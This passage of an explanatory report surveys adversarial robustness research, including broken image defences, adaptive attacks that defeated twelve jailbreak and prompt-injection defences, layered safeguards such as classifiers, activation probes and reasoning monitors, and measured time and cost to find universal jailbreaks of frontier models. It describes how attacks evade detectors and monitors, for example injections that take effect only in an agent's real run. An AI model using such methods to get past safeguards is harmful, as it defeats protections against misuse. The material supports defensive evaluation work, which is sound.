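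This limit made robustness measurable, although real attackers don't have to obey it. Such small changes rarely alter what a picture shows, so the original label remains correct and a program can check whether an attack has worked. Training uses calculus to compute how each weight affects the error, and an attacker can use the same method to compute how each pixel affects it. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any that have gone past the limit, and repeats. No attack can try every possible δ, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack may lower the measurement.

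### A decade of broken defences

One early defence, defensive distillation, trained a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Its inventors reported that it cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also withstood a second known attack. The next month, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time, with or without the defence.

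Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they examined. One detector of adversarial handwritten digits caught 98.5% of them when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attacker knew about the detector and searched for images that would fool both it and the classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose by only about 10%. The detector had learned to recognise the output of one attack, so a slightly different attack could evade it.

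Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified a common reason why defences looked stronger than they were. Seven of the nine defences they studied from one leading conference interfered with the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to work out which way to move each pixel. A defence might, for example, round off pixel values before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls, even though adversarial examples still exist. The researchers got round this by running the real defence forwards but treating the rounding step as if it did nothing when they computed the gradient. With this and two related techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

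They also listed symptoms of a faulty evaluation. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without. With no limit on the distortion, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. Results that break these rules suggest the attack is failing for a technical reason. Adversarial training passed the checks. The version Athalye and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, which generated fresh attacks against the network throughout training, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

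By 2020 most researchers who proposed defences knew that they should test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being attacked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past 13 published defences whose developers had tried to do this. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be carefully tailored to each defence.

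Despite that warning, one of the top computer security conferences in 2024 published Sabre, a defence that filters an image before it reaches the network. The Sabre paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time, down from 29%. Carlini (2024) pointed out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that some of the results were impossible. The model supposedly kept about 93% accuracy at a distortion large enough to turn any picture solid grey and, on one dataset, was more accurate under attack than without one.

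Carlini changed one line of Sabre's evaluation code, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The authors revised the defence three times, and he broke each revision with an edit of similar size. In the last version, the standard attack raised accuracy to 100%, so he reasoned that following the gradient in the opposite direction might lower it. He added a minus sign to the attack's step size, and accuracy fell to 4%, worse than random guessing among ten labels. The authors replied that they had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks, and that designing one against Sabre was outside the scope of their paper. But real attackers can still design attacks specifically against Sabre.

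The best defences have held up far better than Sabre, though progress has been slow. The highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is 73.71%, compared with 65.87% for the best entry from 2020 and 0% for an ordinary model. The leading model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. A rival scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard set of attacks but 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design. Making models robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that 98 robust models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than the best ordinary classifier.

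*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which presented the leading model, estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power went into training. People also scored about 90% on the same attacked images in a small trial, because some of the pictures no longer looked like their original labels, so even the field's clearest definition of success is slightly wrong. Scaling the best existing method to match people is impractical, since it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

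### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the lessons from images to language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results and using the most promising prompts to improve the next round. The team ran this loop in four ways.

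- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to estimate which changes of token would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains another language model as the attacker. It makes five attempts at a time and gets a score after each.
- Search keeps a pool of candidate texts, which a language model rewrites in the light of earlier results, with up to 800 queries for each task.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

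Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted and which is not, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording, found by computer search, that discourages harmful answers. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Many successful injections presented the malicious action as a step needed for the user's own task, so reminding the model of that task did not help. The reinforcement learning attack beat RPO on 98% of harmful requests, and the gradient attack did so on 96%.

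Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ, which targets prompt injections, and on every harmful request against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. Against MetaSecAlign, another defence against prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with search. Nasr and colleagues compare this with adversarial training for images, which gave real robustness only when it generated new attacks during training, and only against the kind of attack it used.

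Four defences are separate detectors that screen text for injections. Search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The injections that got through often read like routine office instructions, and a detector strict enough to stop them would also block many real office instructions.

The remaining two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a hidden key while it reads the suspicious text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. The attackers still completed their own task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the same action appears in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. Search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON. When the attacker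 knew the design, it wrote injections that took effect only in the real run, and success rose to 95%.

For seven of the defences, Nasr and colleagues also compared different underlying models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The success rates below are the share of attack scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

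| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
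| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, but that result depends partly on the model. GPT-5 Mini resisted much better, although the researchers expect that running several searches in parallel would break it too. PIGuard, the strongest detector, also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

### How the evaluations went wrong

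The usual mistake is to test a defence only on known attacks. A designer collects jailbreaks or injections that worked on earlier models, trains or tunes the defence on some of them, and tests it on others from the same collection or a similar one. The defence can then do well just by recognising features the attacks share. The test can also give a good result when there is no defence at all. The fixed attack in AgentDojo never worked on an unprotected GPT-5 Mini, but a search for attacks then succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A designer who had added a filter and run only the fixed attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the filter.

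More careful designers also run an automated attack, but often with too few queries. The best-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce one 20-token suffix. A shorter run may fail only because it stopped early.

The attack is also usually a standard one that nobody has adapted to the defence. Its scoring doesn't reward text for avoiding a detector, so it keeps producing text that the detector blocks. An adaptive attacker includes the detector in the score and looks for text that gets past both the model and the detector, as Carlini and Wagner did with images in 2017. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) adds that an attacker who reads each response can learn where a defence works and where it fails, while prompts from a fixed set cannot change.

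All these tests end in a low attack success rate, which the designer then reports as robustness, even though a failed attack shows only that the defence withstood that attack. Nasr and colleagues conclude that evaluators can at best try hard to break a defence and fail. The designer also has to publish first, after which attackers can study the design for as long as they like. Cryptographers assume from the start that the attacker knows how the system works.

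### Human and automated attackers

Attacks on image classifiers needed little from human experts beyond the code, because gradient descent found adversarial examples better than any person could. Text is harder to search automatically. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but there is no token slightly different from "bomb", and swapping one word can change a model's response unpredictably. Success is also harder to score. A program can check whether a label has changed, but it has to estimate whether an answer is harmful, and an automated attacker may exploit errors in the estimate. Against StruQ, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning got high scores by repeating a phrase many times, without meaningfully breaking the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every reported success by hand.

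People can recognise when an attempt is nearly working and invent a new approach when the old one stalls. Contestants defeated all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A crowd of people is a much better test than a single run of this software, but the software was already competitive with a committed individual in 2025.

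In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told AI alignment researchers that he could check an image defence in about two days but doubted anyone knew how to check one for language models. He said text might be easier to defend because it offers fewer possible inputs than images, but nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked. His field had written about 9,000 papers in ten years and made little progress, even though its problem had a clear definition and a reliable automatic attack.

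Automation has since taken over more of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do. The reinforcement-learning attacker of 2025 received the methods section of each defence's paper, though people still wrote a scoring rule for each defence. According to the title of a 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues, cited in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), automated research has discovered state-of-the-art attack algorithms for language models. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) describes a system that first tries several basic attacks and then builds on the features that get through multiple layers of defence. The search attack of 2025 used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite its prompts, and much more capable models are available now. Its 69% result therefore probably underestimates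 what automation can do against the same targets, though newer targets may also be harder to break.

### Large budgets and isolated defences

Defenders can object that these tests give the attacker unrealistic resources. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. They argue that a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break in a day does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. That is a fair answer to claims of near-perfect robustness, but it is less useful to a developer who accepts that a jailbreak exists and wants to make it harder to find.

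Their own figures suggest that the budget mattered less than the objection implies, at least for the search attack. Across the seven defences in the table, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 14 to 46 on Gemini and from 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting raised the median on Gemini from 13 queries to 14. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, but an attacker who succeeds within a hundred queries does not need a large budget.

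A better objection is that the study's attackers had advantages that real attackers may lack. The search received each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide, and the reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers used the target model's own token probabilities. The tests also didn't include a provider that closes an account after a run of blocked requests. Each difference would slow a real attack, but the study doesn't show by how much.

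The researchers also mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas developers combine them. They report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, but give no separate success rates for those combinations. Their other results allow a rough check of how much combining defences helps, because MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B and they tested both models behind the same seven defences. In most cases, the retraining barely changed the success rate. Behind PIGuard it was 61% with ordinary Llama and 64% with MetaSecAlign, and behind Model Armor it was 82% with both. The largest improvement was with MELON, where success fell from 95% to 84%. But the median number of queries rose by a factor of two to six, from 45 to 93 with PIGuard and from 13 to 77 with MELON. Combining these defences therefore made attacks take more queries, but most attacks still succeeded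 and the effort was still modest. Commercial safeguards have more layers and often stronger ones, so the effort needed to break them has to be measured separately.

The results also depend on which defences are tested. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. An injection cannot redirect a fixed plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. They also do not prevent jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user who sets the task.

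## How hard are frontier models to jailbreak in 2026?

Jailbreaking a leading model in 2026 can take 15 minutes with a prompt copied from social media, or several hours of work by experts the developer has given special access. The effort depends on who runs the model, what the attacker wants from it and how much of the system the attacker can see. Much of the difference comes from safeguards outside the model, and the best-protected services use several layers of them.

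### How layered safeguards work

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, sorts the technical measures into those that shape the model and those applied around it. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. After deploying it, they can monitor its use and control who gets access.

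Suppose a user asks for help with a dangerous pathogen, writes the request in Base64 and wants the answer in the same code. An input classifier reads the prompt before the model responds, but it will miss the request if it can't decode Base64. The model itself may refuse, or it may have learned to read Base64 without learning to refuse in it. If it starts to comply, a detector on its internal activity has a chance to notice. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations a₁ to aₙ at some layer and raises an alarm if

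w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > t

where training has set the weights w and the developer chooses the threshold t. The model has to work out what the request means in order to answer it, so the probe may pick up a meaning that the encoded text hides. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, say such detectors are in many cases harder to bypass than filters that read only text.

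A reasoning monitor reads the notes that many models write for themselves before answering. These notes may be in plain language even when the answer is in code, and developers don't have to train the model to follow users' style requests in them. An output classifier then checks the answer and can cut it off partway. Account-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and the provider can close the account.

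Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-known example of the input and output layers. Anthropic writes rules for what to allow and what to block, has language models generate example conversations from them, and trains classifiers on the examples. According to the title of its 2025 paper, the classifiers went through thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said in a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that a team from the institute had also tested the classifiers, found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. Anthropic published a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in 2026, and Timm and colleagues cite it as an example of detection from a model's internal activity.

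OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it, real-time scanning of certain conversations, and automated systems that search for patterns across conversations. When OpenAI tested its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol against multi-turn jailbreaks without these outer layers, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Any large gain in the service's overall security therefore probably came from the added layers.

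Adding layers helps most when they fail on different inputs. Three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent. But an attacker looks for an input that evades all of them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, gives the example of a conversation in a language or code that the model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not. The input and output filters would then both miss the attack. A probe or an account-level monitor might still detect it, because it relies on different evidence.

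Every layer also blocks some harmless requests. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will block 95 of the attempts and about 1,000 harmless requests. OpenAI says its safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The trade-off is worse for hacking than for biological weapons, because security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals. Screening also uses computing power. A linear probe needs little of it because the model has already computed the activations, so a developer can run one on every answer and use a larger classifier only on the suspicious ones.

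### How long experts need

UK AISI has spent years attacking the safeguards of most leading developers, with their cooperation. By late 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. To count, a jailbreak has to extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. The institute measures robustness by how long its experts have to work to find such a jailbreak, which varies enormously between systems.

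| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked for biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, attacked for different kinds of request | about 10 minutes for other harmful requests | about 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The second row explains why a model can look secure in its developer's safety report even though users post successful jailbreaks on social media a day later. Developers have concentrated on biological weapons, and a classifier trained to detect questions about pathogens won't block requests for insults or scams. Even within a protected category, UK AISI found requests that the model answered without a jailbreak.

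Davies calls expert time a rough metric, and it can mislead in both directions. The team already knew the ten-minute attack from public sources, while the seven-hour one was new, so the fortyfold difference partly reflects the gap between looking up an attack and inventing one. A novice would need far longer than seven hours. The team has also kept improving its methods, so seven hours of its time in late 2025 was probably a harder test than seven hours a year earlier. The systems also change during testing. In 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype of OpenAI's biological safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. The two teams met roughly weekly from May until the release of GPT-5 in August.

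In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks with many steps, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, citing OpenAI's system card. By then, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on one chip, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The six or seven hours needed in 2025 and 2026 don't show that progress has stopped, because the 2025 figure is for biology and the 2026 figures are for hacking, which is harder to guard against.

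### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI tried to replace expert time with a figure anyone could reproduce. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack has a core strategy that carries the harmful request, and may add a false claim of authority, invented earlier conversation, an encoding or a scripted follow-up. The blocks combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

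They tested these 1,500 attacks in stages to save money. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. If it succeeded on at least half the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. Attacks that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as universal.

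| Model, July 2026 | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. The hand-picked attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says an attack that worked on Grok in every domain cost $58, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for biology.

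The dollar figures depend heavily on method. The $58 is FAR.AI's total spending on the random search, about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to find just one. They multiplied the price of a query by the number of queries per candidate and the number of candidates tried, discounting near-identical jailbreaks. An attacker who screens candidates cheaply before testing them fully would pay $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini, excluding biology. Without screening, the price on Gemini rises to as much as $6,200. The ranking of the models was the same under every setting the researchers used, so it is more reliable than the prices.

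FAR.AI estimates that finding a working attack on Sol or Fable 5 would cost at least about $14,200. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about three in a thousand such attacks work, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The $14,200 is the estimated cost of searching when successes are that rare. It is the same for every model and domain in which FAR.AI found no working attack, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it reflects how far FAR.AI searched and can't be used to rank those models. It applies only to attackers who use FAR.AI's tools and search in the same way.

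Scoring errors could have hidden some successful jailbreaks. Another language model scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, a measured success rate of 75% would mean a true rate of about 98%, so the true rates for Grok and Gemini may be higher than reported. Scoring errors probably don't explain the zeros, because humans who checked 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, close relatives of the two strongest models, found no successful jailbreaks. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

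### Two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI and FAR.AI, which tested against different attackers, reached apparently opposite results on GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of each other. The same had happened with GPT-5.5. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, but FAR.AI later found none in the week of 29 June.

FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which send prepared text and never adjust it in response to the model. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which query the target repeatedly and learn from the results, because running them across thousands of combinations would cost too much. They say static attacks tend to level off against the most robust models, where adaptive ones can still work. One excluded method was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI introduced in February 2026 as an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.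 FAR.AI also tested only chat answers, while UK AISI's jailbreaks let Sol work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

OpenAI also gave the institute privileged access to the system, which Kahn notes probably sped up the work and would not be easy for an ordinary user to reproduce. As a simplified example of how much such access could matter, suppose a system has three layers, and one prompt variation in a hundred gets past each. An attacker who can test the layers separately needs about 100 attempts on each, or 300 in all, and can then try to combine the solutions. An attacker who sees only that the whole system blocked the prompt may need about 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, attempts. Real solutions don't combine so neatly, but an outsider usually can't tell which layer caused a failure.

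Timing may explain some of the difference. The institute tested Sol before its release on 9 July, and FAR.AI tested it the following week, after OpenAI had reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks the institute reported. But the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones, and Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, told Fortune that such patches block particular attacks but not the whole category. The fixes alone are therefore unlikely to explain FAR.AI's zero.

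For Sol, the two results are compatible. Someone who recombines known tricks will probably get nowhere, while a specialist team with the developer's help can break the hacking safeguards in a working day. Neither result shows how long a skilled outsider without that help would take, which is the figure most relevant to a real attack. One clue is that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that unlocked some of Fable 5's hacking abilities within days of its June release. The discovery led the US government to force the model offline for a time. FAR.AI still found nothing when it tested Fable 5 in July.

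### Repeated attempts and account bans

Developers have released stronger models since the summer. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks, and credits new training techniques. The security company Gray Swan tests newer models with one-message and multi-message attacks and reports the share of single attempts that succeed. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed these rates in early December 2026.

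| Model | Chemical weapons, per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Biological weapons, per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |

The columns for an even chance are calculated as if attempts were independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.014, this passes 50% at 50 attempts and reaches 94% at 200.

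Real attempts are not independent, and the average success rate doesn't show how much success varies between attacks. A 1.4% average could mean that every attack works 1.4% of the time, or that one attack in 70 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a bad prompt will never succeed, but an attacker who finds the good prompt has a reusable jailbreak. The real distribution is presumably somewhere between the two, so the number of attempts needed depends on how well the attacker chooses them.

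Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 suggests that jailbreaking success is very unevenly distributed. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent the average of about 1,260 messages would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Many of those who never succeeded probably gave up after a few messages, and lack of skill must explain some of the other failures. Break rates also varied by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

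Account bans change the calculation by making failure costly. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability b of getting the account closed. An attempt then leads to success with probability p, to a ban with probability b(1 − p), or to another attempt. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / [p + b(1 − p)]

With p = 0.014 and b = 0.1, this is about 12%. A persistent attacker would eventually succeed if there were no bans, but with bans needs about eight accounts on average, and six for a slightly better than even chance. Getting eight accounts is a nuisance if each requires only an email address, but may be more than most people can manage if each requires a verified identity and a payment card.

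A provider can also ban a user after a successful jailbreak. Someone who wants help with a long project has to keep using the jailbreak, and each use gives the provider another chance to spot it. FAR.AI's cost formula has no term for closed accounts, and Gray Swan's rates cover single attempts, so both probably understate the difficulty of sustained misuse on a closely monitored service. They may be about right for services that don't monitor users closely.

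### Open-weight models

These outer layers no longer protect a model once its developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads it can run it without classifiers, and no provider can monitor the conversations or close the user's account. According to UK AISI, removing the model's refusals also takes few resources and only basic techniques. Davies estimated in the talk that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

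The testing company Artificial Analysis accounts for this in the safety index it launched on 1 December. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The index uses only common adversarial techniques, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

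DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, shows how little safety training may achieve without other safeguards. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, asked it directly for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every time. They then tried three simple attacks through DeepSeek's own online service. A fake developer mode took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded on every request. Inventing a user with special authorisation took 45 minutes, and writing the opening of the model's answer for it took 150 minutes. Both worked 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

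The 15-minute attack was a prompt that someone had posted on social media for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged. DeepSeek could block that prompt on its own service, but it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard, and used open-weight models to rate them because proprietary models often refused.

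A developer who wants to publish weights safely has to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. UK AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can do this while preserving useful abilities, but says it's still unclear how precise or effective the method can be. Without such filtering, the safeguards on closed models only delay access to dangerous capabilities. In late 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, which gives governments and companies about that long to prepare before someone can get the same capability without safeguards.

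## Do larger models and longer reasoning bring robustness?

Layered safeguards take a lot of work to build, and it would be easier if models became more robust as they improved. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, noted that AI safety researchers had often assumed this would happen, because adversarial attacks exploit mistakes and more capable systems make fewer of them. For example, a model that understood a request for a bomb recipe should still recognise it with gibberish added to the end. The essay was more pessimistic, even though it defined solving adversarial robustness only as making it impractical for anyone to exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would do this before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that they would do it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would.

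### Size without safety training

Testing this idea requires models that differ in size and little else. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia, a family of open models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, and several sizes of the more modern Qwen2.5. The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers that answer a single question, such as whether an email is spam, so that a program could check whether an attack had worked. They attacked the models by adding a few tokens to the text, and usually found those tokens with the kind of gradient search that produces jailbreak suffixes.

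Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of the project, reported that a different random seed, or a slightly earlier snapshot of the same model, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size.

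The attacker's returns were much more regular. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computing power spent on the attack, the results roughly fitted

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c × κᵃ

where c and a depend on the model and the task. Suppose a is 0.5. Going from a 1% success rate to 50% multiplies the left side by 99, so it takes 99², or about 9,800, times as much computing. That is a steep price, but the formula contains no point at which further spending stops helping.

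### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for a model f with a low average loss L, which measures how wrong the output f(x) is for an input x whose correct label is y. Adversarial training looks for the f that minimises

average over (x, y) of [ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

where T is the set of changes an attacker can make without altering the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the most damaging change. The outer minimisation is the defender's task of adjusting the weights until even that change does little harm.

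For the CIFAR-10 photographs, T was the set of all changes of at most 8/255 to each number. For a harmful request, T includes every rewording, role-play and encoding that leaves the request harmful. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that a developer can often judge whether a particular rewording belongs in T but can't search the whole set. Developers therefore train models on the attacks they know, so attackers look for others.

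Howe and colleagues ran this process in rounds, each time attacking the current model, adding 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and training on a mixture of the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computing power, because each round used more. They were also more robust to slightly unfamiliar attacks. In the spam task, when the adversarial tokens moved from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens moved to the beginning, no model reliably stayed robust.

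The researchers then measured how much an attacker had to spend to reach a 2% success rate as the defender spent more on training. The relationship was roughly

attack cost = k × (training cost)ˢ

If s were 1, doubling the training compute would double the compute needed for an attack. In the study, s was below 1 for every model size. With s at 0.7, for example, ten times as much training would make an attack take only five times as much compute. FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave, who co-authored the study, said in a talk that defence also took orders of magnitude more compute than attack in absolute terms (Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*). This comparison slightly overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the defender trains the model once, while the attack figure is the compute needed to fool it on one input. However, a universal jailbreak also lets the attacker spread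 that compute over many inputs.

Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than training it to resist. But the trend was found in small classifiers tested against one family of attacks, so it is weak evidence about chatbots whose users can type anything.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applies adversarial training to models that write full answers. It trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other, so the attacks keep changing. The success rates of two automated attacks that write readable prompts fell from 45.0% and 48.8% against the original model to 7.2% and 10.0% after training. The success rate of an attack that searches for nonsense suffixes fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. Robustness again improved most against readable prompts,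 which the training had concentrated on.

### Superhuman Go programs

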